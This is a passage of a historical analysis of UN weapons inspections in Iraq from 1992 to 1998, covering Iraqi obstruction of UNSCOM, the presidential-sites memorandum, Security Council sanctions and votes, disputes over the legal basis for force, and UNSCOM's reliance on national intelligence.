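The Security Council never withdrew the inspectors' right to enter any site in Iraq, but Iraq limited that right in practice. Guards kept inspectors waiting at gates, and Iraqi negotiators won special procedures for security buildings. In the autumn of 1997, Iraq expelled the American inspectors and declared presidential compounds closed. The inspectors usually got in eventually, but often so late, or with so much warning, that they could no longer learn what they had come for.

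### Waiting outside, 1992–1993

In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of the Ministry of Agriculture in Baghdad altogether, whereas in the car-park standoff of September 1991 they already had the documents. UNSCOM had what it considered reliable information that the ministry held archives on the banned programmes. Iraq refused to let a team in on 6 July, and the president of the Security Council declared the same day that this was a "material and unacceptable breach" of Resolution 687. Iraq kept refusing until 29 July. UNSCOM wrote in its chronology that the evidence its inspectors then gathered inside was "consistent with the removal of items" during the delay.

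The wording is cautious because signs of removal do not show what was removed. Neither UNSCOM nor Iraq could prove whether the archives had been there. A three-week delay would have mattered much less at a large plant like Tarmiya, but someone can clear files out of a building in an afternoon. Delays at the gate therefore did more harm as UNSCOM turned from looking for factories to looking for documents.

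Iraq also tried to limit what the inspectors could see from the air. In April 1992 it called for an end to UNSCOM's surveillance flights and hinted that the aircraft and its pilot might be in danger, but it dropped the threat after the Council protested. In January 1993 it barred UNSCOM from flying its own aircraft into the country and allowed the flights only after Western air raids.

Iraq's refusal in June and July 1993 to allow cameras at the two missile test stands did less harm. A camera can record every engine test, while an inspector who visits occasionally will probably miss one. UNSCOM lost some weeks of observation before Iraq relented, but it could watch the stands from then on. Delay harms monitoring much less than it harms a search, because a search depends on finding things before they are moved.

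### The procedures for sensitive sites

UNSCOM's chronology lists no further refusals of entry until March 1996, although Iraq twice threatened to stop cooperating altogether. The standoffs resumed when the inspectors changed their targets. After receiving the chicken-farm documents, the inspectors wanted to know who had hidden them, and between 8 and 18 March they went to sites they linked to the concealment. Iraq delayed them at five sites for up to 17 hours, which is long enough to empty an office. They got into all five without any new agreement, and the Council did not protest until 19 March, when the inspection was over.

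In June a team arrived to inspect six sites, most of them belonging to the Republican Guard and the Special Republican Guard, and Iraq refused it entry to four. The Council demanded immediate access on 12 June, but Iraq turned the team away from another site the next day. Ekéus reported in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996) that the Council then sent him to Baghdad, and that he and Tariq Aziz signed a joint statement on 22 June. In it, Iraq promised "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to every site, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's "legitimate security concerns".

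Ekéus had first proposed that Iraq accept the Council's resolutions. Iraqi officials did not want to endorse texts that condemned their government, so he redrafted the statement. He also issued separate rules, which UNSCOM called "modalities", for the places Iraq considered sensitive. Iraq said these places were the premises of its intelligence and security services and of the two Guards.

Under the new rules, the inspectors still arrived without notice. If Iraq declared the site sensitive, it had to freeze all movement there at once, and the inspectors waited for a senior Iraqi official to arrive. A small team (four people in September 1997, for example) then went in, while others watched the exits and a helicopter could watch from above.

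Ekéus explained his reasons at a press briefing on 24 June, which the United Nations (1996) summarised. He called it a dilemma that the organisations hiding weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. He said Iraq had made a real sacrifice by accepting the statement, and added, "I have full confidence that this will hold."

Ekéus still defended the rules fifteen years later. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, he testified that they allowed some delay without giving up control of the site, and that every Council member except the United States and Britain had welcomed them. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA when the rules were introduced and later led UNMOVIC, wrote that the Americans and some others thought Ekéus had limited a right the Council had granted, and that the Iraqis thought so too.

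The inspectors lost little by waiting if the staff obeyed the freeze and moved nothing. Otherwise, the rules gave the staff warning and time to clear their desks. UNSCOM could watch the gates and the yard, but it had to trust Iraq about what happened indoors.

### The first test

Ekéus's confidence lasted about three weeks. On 16 July Iraq stopped a team on the road to a site, saying the route crossed "presidential areas", and it did so again two days later. UNSCOM called off the mission. Aziz told Ekéus by telephone that there had been confusion on both sides, and offered to arrange a visit that he would attend himself.

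The visit took place on 21 July, and the site belonged to the Special Republican Guard. Iraqi officials conceded that some vehicle movements nearby could have looked suspicious, but said the vehicles had been carrying concrete pillars the size and shape of Scud missiles. UNSCOM asked when the pillars had moved, where they had come from and where they were now. Iraq's story may have been true, but the inspectors had arrived five days late, as guests of the deputy prime minister, and had little chance of checking it on the spot. At talks in August, according to the United Nations (1996), Iraq attributed the recent trouble to "confusion and misunderstandings" and reaffirmed its duty to give access.

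Iraq limited access to people as well. In early July 1996 it insisted on choosing whom the inspectors would interview and setting the guidelines, and Ekéus withdrew the team. The two sides reached an understanding in August. But when UNSCOM asked to see 18 people in June 1997, Iraq produced only one and said the others had done nothing of interest to the inspectors. After the Council protested, Iraq became more helpful, and the only person it refused to produce in the following months was a minister. But many of the answers were fragmentary or contradicted each other.

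### Burning files in Baghdad

Ekéus told the Council that in June 1997 Iraqi escorts on UNSCOM's helicopters had manhandled inspectors, grabbed a co-pilot's controls and threatened to shut off a fuel pump. Iraq also refused entry to three sites that month, and its officials said they were acting on instructions from the highest authority.

Butler succeeded Ekéus on 1 July, and in September the rules for sensitive sites failed repeatedly. Butler describes the failures in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997). On 13 September, an Iraqi officer aboard a helicopter manhandled an inspector who was trying to photograph vehicles moving inside a site that Iraq was supposed to have frozen. The four inspectors who entered the site found signs that somebody had moved or removed documents. Two days later, Iraq failed to freeze another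 site. "In that case, the modalities were violated," Butler said on 16 September, as quoted by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

On 17 September Aziz replied that the incidents were small and unintended, and that he had ordered his officials to follow the rules. The same day, inspectors waited 50 minutes outside a building in central Baghdad for a senior Iraqi to arrive. They watched and filmed people inside moving files, burning documents and emptying cans of ash into a nearby river. Butler wrote that this "invalidated the inspection itself". The film does not show whether Aziz was lying about his orders or the security services ignored them.

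Butler later told both Iraq and the Council that Ekéus's original rules "did not work". They did fail as a way to search for documents, because UNSCOM could record a breach of the freeze but could not stop one. But the realistic alternative in June 1996 was no entry at all, and inspectors were refused entry at four of the six sites that month. Under the rules, inspectors at least saw some of what Iraq was doing, though they never learned what was in the burnt papers.

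Getting in later did not always help either. One of the sites Iraq had closed to inspectors in June was a directorate of its intelligence service that ran clandestine operations. When inspectors entered it on 29 September, its director told them that his staff only did research and analysis and had nothing to do with buying banned goods. UNSCOM had information that contradicted him, but the visit produced very little.

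These clashes were a small part of the work. Between April and October 1997, visiting teams inspected more than 170 sites and inspectors based in Iraq carried out more than 700 inspections. Iraq refused entry outright six times, and Butler acknowledged that most inspections went ahead without hindrance. He also argued that some sites were more important than others and that UNSCOM needed access to "those which count". This is a fair point, since access to many factories would not make up for being kept out of an important archive. But he also told the Council that with full access UNSCOM would very probably find banned items, and the searches after 2003 did not support this.

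### The expulsion of the Americans

In October 1997 Iraq began to dispute who could inspect. In a letter of 12 October, summarised by the Iraq Inquiry, Aziz complained that the United States and Britain were trying to overthrow the Iraqi government and had too much influence over UNSCOM. In another letter, now in the UN Archives, Iraq complained that after thousands of inspections UNSCOM had still not submitted the report that would lead to the end of the oil embargo. On 29 October Iraq announced that it would no longer deal with UNSCOM's American staff and gave them a week to leave. It also wanted UNSCOM to stop using the American U-2 surveillance aircraft.

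On 3 November Iraqi officials told a missile team that it could carry on without its American members. If UNSCOM had agreed, Iraq would have gained a veto over the choice of inspectors, although the monitoring plan required Iraq to accept anyone UNSCOM sent. The team did not go in, and neither did other teams over the following days. On 7 November Iraq even blocked a team that had come to change the cassettes in air samplers.

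The interruption also affected monitoring. By 5 November Iraq had moved important dual-use equipment out of view of UNSCOM's cameras, and somebody had tampered with them. Butler warned that he could no longer verify that gyroscopes and laboratory equipment were not being used for banned purposes, according to the news agency IPS. Iraq admitted moving equipment.

On 13 November, a day after a new Council resolution, Iraq ordered the Americans out immediately. It refused to let them wait for a flight the next day, so eight inspectors drove to Jordan overnight. Butler withdrew most of the others and left a skeleton staff in Baghdad to look after the premises and equipment. Russia then negotiated with Iraq, which agreed on 20 November to take back the full staff, Americans included. Inspections resumed two days later.

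Iraq had given way on the inspectors' nationality, but UNSCOM never recovered the lost weeks of monitoring. When Butler asked what had happened to the equipment that Iraq had moved, Iraq replied that he did not need to know. On 26 November inspectors found that somebody had cut the power cables to cameras at one site, which Iraqi officials blamed on a psychopath. In January 1998 Butler reported that UNSCOM had found no direct evidence of banned use, but the cameras could not show what Iraq had done with the equipment while it was out of sight.

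On 12 January Iraq again objected to inspectors' nationality, saying that an inspection team had too many American and British members, and the next day it provided no escorts. UNSCOM withdrew the team, which did not carry out its inspections until March.

### Eight compounds

In July 1996 Iraq cited a "presidential area" when it objected to the use of a road. In the autumn of 1997 it made the same claim to close whole sites. It stopped teams on their way to three of them, on 27 and 29 September and 1 October, saying that they were "presidential/residential" and out of bounds. The chief inspector offered to follow the rules for sensitive sites, but Iraq still refused. UNSCOM cancelled all three inspections because any search after such a delay would have had little credibility.

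In December Aziz told Butler that Iraq divided its territory into five kinds of site, which the Iraq Inquiry lists:

- **Normal sites:** inspectors could enter without restriction.
- **National security sites:** the rules for sensitive sites applied, but the most secret rooms stayed closed.
- **Presidential and sovereign sites:** Iraq would allow no inspections or overflights "under any circumstances".
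- **Civilian sites and private homes:** UNSCOM would need the owner's permission.
- **Foreign sites:** UNSCOM would have to deal with the owners directly.

The resolutions made no such distinctions. Had UNSCOM accepted the list, Iraq could have closed a building by putting it in a different category.

Yet at the same meeting Aziz agreed to improve the rules for sensitive sites. Team size would depend on how large and complex the site was, and Iraq would shorten the wait. The chief inspector could also go in at once with an Iraqi escort to make sure nobody moved or burned anything. These changes addressed what had gone wrong in September. Iraq broke the existing arrangements again on 22 December, but in March 1998 it followed the new ones at several sites, including the Ministry of Defence, and Butler reported that they had worked.

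By January 1998 the dispute had narrowed to eight presidential sites. Iraq proposed that UNSCOM stay away from presidential and sovereign sites for three months, while the United States built up its forces in the Gulf. Nobody outside Iraq knew exactly where the compounds began and ended, so Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, sent surveyors in mid-February to establish their size and boundaries. The compounds contained more than 1,000 buildings, so Iraq was asking the inspectors to stay out of much more than a few palaces.

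Annan flew to Baghdad on 20 February and signed a memorandum of understanding with Aziz three days later. Iraq again promised UNSCOM and the IAEA immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access. In the text published by the United Nations (1998), UNSCOM agreed to respect Iraq's concerns about "national security, sovereignty and dignity". The usual procedures would apply everywhere except at the eight compounds, which inspectors would enter as part of a Special Group that also included senior diplomats. Annan chose the diplomats and appointed Jayantha Dhanapala, the UN's under-secretary-general for disarmament, to head the group.

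Annan also drew up the detailed entry procedures, which the United Nations (1998) issued in March. The procedures made the diplomats observers and let the heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA decide how many experts to send. The Arms Control Association counted 20 diplomats and 88 UNSCOM staff. Charles Duelfer, the American deputy chairman of UNSCOM, led the experts, and the diplomats included another American, Ryan Crocker, so Iraq again did not get its way on nationality.

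### What an announced visit could show

Iraq had ample warning of the visits to its presidential sites. It had known since 23 February that inspectors would come, and in March Butler said publicly in Baghdad that the first visits would probably take place within ten days, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Dhanapala gave Iraq formal notice on 25 March (United Nations, 1998). *Report of the Special Group established for entries into Iraqi presidential sites* (Dhanapala, 1998) dates the visits from 26 March to 2 April, and UNSCOM recorded the whole mission as complete on 4 April.

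Iraq cooperated fully and opened every building. According to the Minnesota Daily's *U.N. inspector says no material on weapons found in palaces* (1998), the senior Iraqis who accompanied the inspectors included Aziz and Abed Hamid Mahmoud, the presidential secretary whom UNSCOM's sources linked to the concealment. The inspectors had found no weapons material after visiting six of the eight compounds.

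The inspectors had not expected to make major discoveries. They were there to conduct a baseline survey, recording what was present so that later teams could look for changes. They clarified the boundaries and judged whether each building could be used to store or make weapons. A large production plant would have been hard to dismantle without a trace in a month, so the visits were reasonable evidence that the palaces did not contain one.

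The announced visits were poor evidence about anything Iraq could move by truck. The inspectors found many buildings largely empty, and Iraqi officials said they had cleared them in expectation of a military strike. This was entirely plausible, since American forces were gathering in the Gulf, but officials would also have said it if they had removed files to hide them from the inspectors. An unannounced visit might have shown which explanation was true, but it would have needed Iraq's permission.

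UNSCOM asked for 24 hours' notice of any changes at the compounds, so that the survey would remain useful. General Amer Rashid objected that such an agreement would imply a continuing right of access, and said that this was not Iraq's position.

### Two readings of the memorandum

Supporters saw the memorandum as a way of opening closed buildings without a war. The Acronym Institute's *Conflict Narrowly Averted in Iraq*, written soon afterwards, judged that the memorandum had "almost certainly averted military strikes". Butler defended it too. According to IPS, he pointed out that inspectors could now enter the eight compounds, which Aziz had told him in December were absolutely off limits. In May the Security Council welcomed the better access.

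Others objected that Annan had conceded a principle. Resolution 687 let UNSCOM choose any site, whereas the new procedures referred to the "special nature of the presidential sites" and required diplomats to accompany the inspectors. The Secretary-General now helped decide how inspectors entered certain buildings, which UNSCOM had previously decided. The United States accepted the deal in principle but worried about the Special Group. Iraq could also conclude that it got better terms by refusing than by complying, since the places it had opened without resistance had no special protection.

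The memorandum conceded little on paper. It covered "initial and subsequent entries", so Rashid's claim that there was no continuing right of access contradicted what Aziz had signed about six weeks earlier. But the objectors had the better case in practice, because UNSCOM's chronology lists no second entry to the compounds before Iraq halted cooperation in August 1998, and Iraq knew the date of the first entry in advance. They still needed to explain how UNSCOM would have got in without the memorandum. Bombing might have punished Iraq for refusing access, but inspectors would still have needed Iraq to let them in.

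### Refusal, protest, entry

Many of these disputes seem to follow one pattern, in which Iraq refused access, the Council protested, and the two sides negotiated entry. The table shows how closely the main cases fit this pattern.

| What Iraq blocked | Time until access | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Agriculture, July 1992 | 23 days | Entry after a Council protest |
| Cameras at test stands, June 1993 | Some weeks | Iraq accepted the cameras |
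| Five sites, March 1996 | Up to 17 hours | Entry before the Council protested |
| Four sites, June 1996 | No entry that month | A general promise and new rules |
| Road to a Guard site, July 1996 | 5 days | A visit with Aziz present |
| Intelligence directorate, June 1997 | Over three months | Entry, with little learned |
| Teams with American members, November 1997 | 19 days | Russia brokered their return |
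| Team with Americans and Britons, January 1998 | About seven weeks | Entry under improved rules |
| Presidential sites, from September 1997 | About six months | Announced visits with diplomats |

The pattern fits July 1996 and the presidential sites best. It does not fit March 1996, when the inspectors got in before the Council said anything. In June 1996 the negotiators settled how inspectors would enter sites in future, but this did not help the team that Iraq had just turned away. In January 1993 UNSCOM's flights resumed only after air raids. Sometimes Iraq kept refusing. It would not let UNSCOM land its aeroplanes at Rasheed airbase, close to the inspectors' Baghdad headquarters, although the Council had given UNSCOM its choice of airfields. Aziz told Butler in 1997 that UNSCOM could use Rasheed once he himself could fly from there to Amman. Iraq was still refusing in April 1998.

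The Council usually protested within days, so slow diplomacy in New York does not explain the long delays. Its protests reaffirmed the right of access but could not restore the surprise that a search needed. While diplomats argued about access, the inspectors' work on the weapons also stopped. In April 1998 Butler reported that the four-month crisis over American inspectors and access to presidential palaces had resulted in "virtually no progress in verifying disarmament". He added that if Iraq had intended this, it had largely succeeded.

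## Why did Security Council pressure fail to secure lasting cooperation?

The Security Council's pressure sometimes got Iraq to let inspectors into a site or allow a flight, but it rarely changed Iraq's behaviour for long. The Council would not ease the oil embargo in return for partial compliance, and American presidents suggested that even full compliance would not end it. Military threats worked faster, but mostly for demands that Iraq could meet at once. By 1998 the Council's members also disagreed about who had the right to carry out those threats.

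### The oil embargo

Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the ban on buying Iraqi oil would stay in place until the UN Security Council agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step, including the arrangements for long-term monitoring. Paragraph 21 let the Council "reduce or lift" the restrictions on Iraq's civilian imports, but paragraph 22 had no provision for easing the oil ban in part.

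The Council could have changed this. In paragraph 28 it had agreed to review the embargo regularly in light of Iraq's compliance, and it could always amend its own resolution. For example, it might have let Iraq sell some oil freely once the missile questions were settled. Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the UN, argued against such partial relief in October 1997, when he told the Council that compliance "was not a voluntary act" and that Iraq either complied or did not. He was right as a matter of law. But Iraq gained nothing when UNSCOM's members agreed a month later that they had effectively accounted for its imported missiles.

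The all-or-nothing rule also made the reward unlikely. If, for illustration, an Iraqi official thought he had a 70 per cent chance of satisfying the inspectors on each of the four types of weapon, and the outcomes were independent, his chance of satisfying them on all four would be 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. If he also thought there was only a one in four chance that the United States would then agree to end the embargo, his chance of any reward would fall to 6 per cent. Iraqi officials had good reason to doubt that the United States would agree.

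In May 1991 President Bush said that he did not want sanctions lifted while Saddam Hussein was in power. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the Secretary of State, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Richardson told the Council that October that compliance would open the way to lifting them, but three weeks later President Clinton said sanctions would last as long as Saddam did. The statements by Bush, Albright and Clinton gave Iraq less reason to stop hiding weapons, but they cannot explain why it started, because it had made that plan before Bush spoke.

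### Food, medicine and leverage

The embargo hurt ordinary Iraqis much more than the officials who decided what to tell UNSCOM. In February 1998 the Council recorded that Iraqis faced a "very serious nutritional and health situation". Nobody has a reliable count of the deaths, and researchers later concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the best-known child mortality survey, from 1999. But many governments believed at the time that the toll was terrible, which made it harder to maintain their support for the sanctions.

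The Council responded with the oil-for-food programme, which it approved unanimously in April 1995. Iraq could sell a limited amount of oil, and the money went into a UN account that paid mainly for food, medicine and other civilian needs. The limit was $1 billion every 90 days at first. On 20 February 1998 the Council raised it to $5.256 billion every 180 days, according to the texts in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003).

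Iraq was still keeping inspectors out of the presidential sites at the time, so this increase was not a reward for cooperation. Bahrain's ambassador thought the extra supplies had helped Kofi Annan's mission to Baghdad that week. But the programme also left the Council with less to withhold. Iraq chose to export no oil under the programme between 8 June and 13 August 1997, and the Council then adjusted the time limits so that Iraq could still earn the full $2 billion for that period. Without that adjustment, Iraqi civilians would have suffered for their government's decision.

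### Raids and troop movements

Force got quicker results in January 1993. *Bypassing the Security Council* (Lobel and Ratner, 1999) describes what led to that month's air raids on Iraq. Iraq had refused to guarantee the safety of UN aircraft carrying inspectors and border observers, crossed into Kuwait without permission, and kept six police posts on the Kuwaiti side of the demilitarised zone. The Council's president declared Iraq in material breach of the ceasefire on 8 and 11 January. American, British and French aircraft bombed air defences in southern Iraq on 13 January, and the United States fired cruise missiles at an industrial complex near Baghdad on 17 January.

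Iraq let UNSCOM's flights resume within a week of the first raid. But it threatened an UNSCOM helicopter in late February, refused cameras at its missile test stands in June, and did not accept long-term monitoring until November. The raids also strained the coalition. France had taken part but said publicly that an American raid had gone beyond the UN resolutions.

In early October 1994 Iraq threatened to stop working with the inspectors unless it saw progress on sanctions, and moved Republican Guard divisions towards Kuwait. The United States rushed forces to the Gulf, and Iraq began to pull back within days. On 15 October the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 949, which demanded that Iraq withdraw the troops it had sent to southern Iraq. Iraq resumed cooperation with UNSCOM, and in November it formally recognised Kuwait's independence and border.

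Iraq did not formally withdraw that recognition, but it threatened to end cooperation again the following July. UNSCOM recorded no refusals of entry between the 1994 crisis and March 1996, so by that measure the pressure had worked. But for much of that time Iraq let the inspectors in while still lying to them about its biological weapons.

Threats worked best when Iraq could comply immediately and everyone could see that it had. Satellites could show whether the troops had left the border, but nobody outside Iraq could tell whether it had disclosed everything about its weapons, or whether a threat to make it do so had succeeded.

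### Penalties on paper

After 1995 the Council responded to most refusals of access with resolutions that cost Iraq little. The Congressional Research Service gives the votes.

| Resolution | Votes for–against | Penalty or warning | What Iraq did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1060, 12 June 1996 | 15–0 | None beyond a demand for access | Turned a team away the next day |
| 1115, 21 June 1997 | 15–0 | Suspended sanctions reviews until October; threatened measures against officials | Refused entry to three more sites |
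| 1134, 23 October 1997 | 10–0, with 5 abstentions | Suspended reviews until April 1998; threatened a travel ban | Announced the expulsion of American staff six days later |
| 1137, 12 November 1997 | 15–0 | Imposed the travel ban | Ordered the Americans out the next day |
| 1154, 2 March 1998 | 15–0 | Warned of "severest consequences" | Opened the presidential sites, then suspended cooperation in August |
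| 1194, 9 September 1998 | 15–0 | Suspended reviews until Iraq reversed its August decision | Ceased cooperation with UNSCOM in October |

The Council regularly reviewed whether to ease sanctions. Suspending these reviews penalized Iraq only if the Council might otherwise have eased some sanctions, and Iraq knew that the United States was unlikely to agree to that.

The travel ban covered officials and soldiers who had helped block the inspectors (United Nations, 1997). The Council still had to draw up a list of names, and it allowed exceptions for approved diplomatic missions. Iraqi security officers probably had few foreign trips planned, so the ban would have restricted them little.

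But the ban was better designed than the embargo in one respect. It would end one day after UNSCOM's chairman reported that Iraq was giving full access, so no permanent member could prolong it with a veto. Iraq could count on this promise of relief, but the Council made it only for a minor penalty.

### The vote of October 1997

In June 1997 all fifteen Council members said they intended to penalise Iraqi officials unless access improved. In October Butler could not report that Iraq was in substantial compliance, yet the Council responded with only another threat. Resolution 1134 threatened a travel ban for the following April. As the Iraq Inquiry records, nine members sponsored the resolution. It passed with ten votes, one more than it needed, while China, Egypt, France, Kenya and Russia abstained.

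They gave their reasons in the debate, which the United Nations' *Security Council Expresses Firm Intention to Take Measures by April 1998* (1997) summarises. Russia's Sergey Lavrov said isolated incidents did not justify new sanctions. He objected that the text did not mention the IAEA's report, since he thought the nuclear file could be considered closed. He also called it illogical to draw up a blacklist before deciding whether to impose the ban.

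France complained that the wording wrongly implied that the Council had already imposed new sanctions. It also cited Butler's appeal for a united response as a reason for abstaining, presumably rather than voting against. China said that Iraq's sovereignty deserved respect and that the Council should not use sanctions as a threat. Kenya thought the text did not reflect the progress described in UNSCOM's own report. Egypt asked the Council to define the inspectors' end goal, a reasonable request because nobody had told Iraq how much evidence would be enough.

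None of the abstainers mentioned money, but Russian and Chinese oil companies had signed contracts with Iraq earlier that year and could not pump oil under them while sanctions lasted. Both governments therefore had a commercial reason to want the embargo to end. That does not make their arguments wrong, and Kenya, which also abstained, had no comparable stake.

The British ambassador, Sir John Weston, replied that his government would not weaken the resolution "to appease Iraq". Richardson rejected rewarding partial progress and said that the Council needed absolute certainty on nuclear weapons. Both sides were reading the same reports, but Russia and France thought Iraq should get some credit for the nearly finished files, while the United States and Britain thought any credit would reduce the pressure to finish the others.

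The abstentions may have encouraged Iraq to expel the Americans when it did, but they probably did not give it the idea. Tariq Aziz had already complained about American influence over UNSCOM on 12 October, before the vote. Iraq announced the expulsion six days after the vote, and the Council condemned Iraq the same evening, at a meeting that lasted six minutes according to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Iraq for Attempt to Dictate Terms of Cooperation* (1997).

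### Did a breach revive the right to use force?

The Council's members also disagreed about whether the United States and Britain could attack Iraq without a new vote. The United States argued that they could, because Resolution 678 of November 1990 had authorised force not only to free Kuwait but also to uphold later resolutions and restore peace in the area. On this view, the ceasefire in Resolution 687 had only suspended that authorisation, and a material breach by Iraq would revive it. Thomas Pickering, by then a senior State Department official, said so publicly in March 1998.

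Lobel and Ratner argue that the permission to use force had expired in 1991 and that only the Council could renew it. They rely partly on a change in wording between two resolutions. When the Council set the terms of a provisional ceasefire in March 1991, it stated that its earlier resolutions kept their "full force and effect". A month later, in Resolution 687, it affirmed them "except as expressly changed" to achieve its goals, "including a formal cease-fire". The formal ceasefire also took effect when Iraq accepted the terms, before it had carried them out.

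The votes and drafts support the same conclusion. India and China abstained in March because the provisional terms kept the permission to use force in effect, but both voted for Resolution 687. The first American draft of Resolution 687 would have let coalition states use all necessary means to guarantee Kuwait's border, and other members rejected that wording. It would be odd for the Council to refuse these states permission to use force to protect the border but silently leave them a broader permission to use it for everything else.

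Another argument is over who decides that a breach is material. Lobel and Ratner point out that the Council or its president found Iraq in material breach several times between August 1991 and January 1993. The United States and Britain pressed the Council to do so again in June 1996, November 1997 and early 1998, but it declined each time. It called Iraq's conduct a "flagrant violation" instead, knowing how the Americans and British would use the phrase "material breach". According to the article, Britain began to argue that it needed no such finding only when it was clear that the Council would not make one.

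The American position had some precedent. After the first raid of January 1993, the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said that it conformed to the Council's resolutions. But the Council's president had declared a material breach days earlier. Lobel and Ratner add that Iraq's violations then included violations of the border, which was at the centre of the original war. The precedent therefore supports the view that states may act after the Council has found a material breach. It gives much less support to the claim the United States and Britain needed by 1998, that states may make that finding themselves.

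Before the 2003 invasion, the U.S. Department of Justice still held in a written opinion that the Council's resolutions gave "continuing authority to use force". Mary Ellen O'Connell's addendum to Kirgis (2003), *Armed Force in Iraq*, reports that the American letter to the Council in March 2003 relied on the revived authorisation of 1990, while the British letter claimed a right to enforce the disarmament resolutions.

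The dispute affected threats as well as attacks, because the UN Charter forbids both. White and Cryer (1999) argue in *Unilateral Enforcement of Resolution 687* that a threat is lawful only if carrying it out would be lawful. They also doubt that threats settle disputes for long, because a state that gives way under pressure may see the result as unjust.

### "Severest consequences"

In early 1998 the United States and Britain threatened air strikes in the dispute over the presidential sites. After Annan returned from Baghdad with an agreement, the two countries wanted the Council to back it with a warning. China, France and Russia opposed any text that allowed "automaticity", the diplomats' term for letting a state attack without a Council ruling that Iraq had broken the agreement. The Associated Press's *Security Council Clash over Iraq Resolution* (1998) reported on 28 February that the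 sponsors had softened "severest consequences" to "very severe consequences".

The final text of Resolution 1154, adopted on 2 March, restored the word "severest" but included no automatic trigger for the use of force. The Jamestown Foundation's *UN Resolution Leaves Washington Frustrated* called it at least a partial defeat for the United States. In the last paragraph, the Council undertook to stay actively involved "in order to ensure implementation". Brazil's ambassador said that this paragraph and other changes had satisfied him that the Council was not giving away its authority.

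The United Nations' *Acting Under Chapter VII, Security Council Endorses Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) records that evening's speeches, which show how little the members had agreed on. Brazil said the sponsors had promised that the resolution gave no automatic permission to use force, and Kenya said it was voting in favor on that basis. China said it was still worried about abuse. Even Japan, one of the two sponsors, said the text did not address the automatic use of force. Weston, speaking for Britain, the other sponsor, said the Council would not tolerate a violation.

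Outside the meeting, Richardson said there was "already sufficient legal authority" for a strike, according to Inter Press Service. A State Department spokesman said the final wording was less relevant than the private discussions.

All fifteen members had therefore voted for a warning without agreeing on what it meant. This made the risk harder for Iraq to judge, because it could expect the Council to refuse to authorise an attack but the United States and Britain to consider attacking anyway.

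### Would a united Council have done better?

The evidence that Council unity produced cooperation is strongest for the early years. In September 1991 a threat of enforcement ended the car-park standoff. Iraq also gave way in January 1993 and October 1994, when Council members largely agreed and American forces were ready to act. Annan said in March 1998 that diplomacy had to be "backed both by force and by fairness", and President Chirac of France also acknowledged that the American and British threats had been useful. Lobel and Ratner suspect that Annan's personal approach mattered more than the threats. Their effects cannot be separated, because Iraq faced both at once.

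But the Council was unanimous on five of the six resolutions in the table, and Iraq defied most of them within days or months. When the penalty was weak, a unanimous Council achieved no more than a divided one. A Council united behind force would probably have got inspectors into more buildings sooner, but it would have found it harder to obtain a complete account of the weapons Iraq had destroyed without reliable records than to gain access.

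The opposite view is that nothing the Council could offer or threaten would have changed Iraq's behaviour. Iraq had kept up its concealment despite raids, sanctions and years of lost oil revenue. Saddam Hussein also had reason to keep inspectors away from his security services whatever the Council did about oil.

The prospect of sanctions relief did influence Iraq, which accepted monitoring in 1993 and admitted to a biological weapons programme in 1995 while it was pressing for an end to sanctions. The Council never tried a smaller reward that Iraq could rely on, such as a fixed easing of the embargo for each completed weapons file.

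Such an offer might still have failed. Iraq refused for years to sell oil on the Council's conditions, and in 1997 it stopped sales for nine weeks, so it evidently cared more about controlling its oil money than about getting supplies. The Council could have offered Iraq some of that control only by giving up part of its main source of pressure while the biological questions were still open.

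## Did the use of national intelligence compromise the Commission?

The use of national intelligence did compromise the Commission, but mainly from 1996 onwards. UNSCOM could not have found Iraq's hidden programmes without photographs, trade records and experts from governments, and accepting them did limited harm to its independence. The serious damage began when inspectors started intercepting Iraqi communications and needed foreign agencies to decode them. In January 1999 American officials admitted that Washington had kept some of the results for its own use. In March the *Washington Post* reported that the United States had also eavesdropped on the Iraqi army through UNSCOM's equipment without telling UNSCOM.

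### What governments supplied

UNSCOM had no satellites or agents of its own. The Security Council had called on all states to help it, and Butler told Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, that about 40 did, including Russia and France. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (June 1992) reported that the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, and that they were running out of leads.

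The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft with its crew and supplied satellite pictures. Aerial photographs were most useful for catching Iraq in false statements. Butler recalled that Iraq named places where it claimed to have buried missiles, but photographs showed no pits there. Inspectors later found the missiles elsewhere.

But the Americans controlled the film. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, joined UNSCOM in 1991 and later led its investigation of Iraqi concealment. In Frontline's interview *What UNSCOM Achieved*, he says he wanted to study whole rolls of film with American analysts, but they told him it would take too many people and too much time. Israel had skilled photo interpreters, so Ekéus let Ritter take the film there from July 1995. Ritter says Washington approved each request in writing, although some American officials disliked losing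 control of what UNSCOM learned.

Israel also passed on tips about Iraqi purchases abroad. According to Ritter, these led to six operations between 1995 and 1998, including one against an Iraqi attempt to buy missile guidance equipment in Romania. He believes UNSCOM would have run out of information by the end of 1995 without Israel. Butler confirmed that Israel was helpful, but Ritter ran the relationship himself and had reason to rate it highly. The sales records that exposed Iraq's biological programme in 1995 came from Western suppliers, and the largest disclosure of documents followed Hussein Kamel's defection.

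Governments also lent staff to UNSCOM. "You don't get weapons experts from the public health or social security ministry," Butler said in another interview, Frontline's *Richard Butler*. Many came from defence or intelligence agencies, and according to Time's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), Russia sent a senior KGB officer. The experts promised in writing not to share what they learned while working for UNSCOM, but Butler assumed that they briefed their governments when they got home. He also knew that some of his staff were leaking reports to their governments while still working for him, and said these staff were not Americans.

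### From receiving intelligence to collecting it

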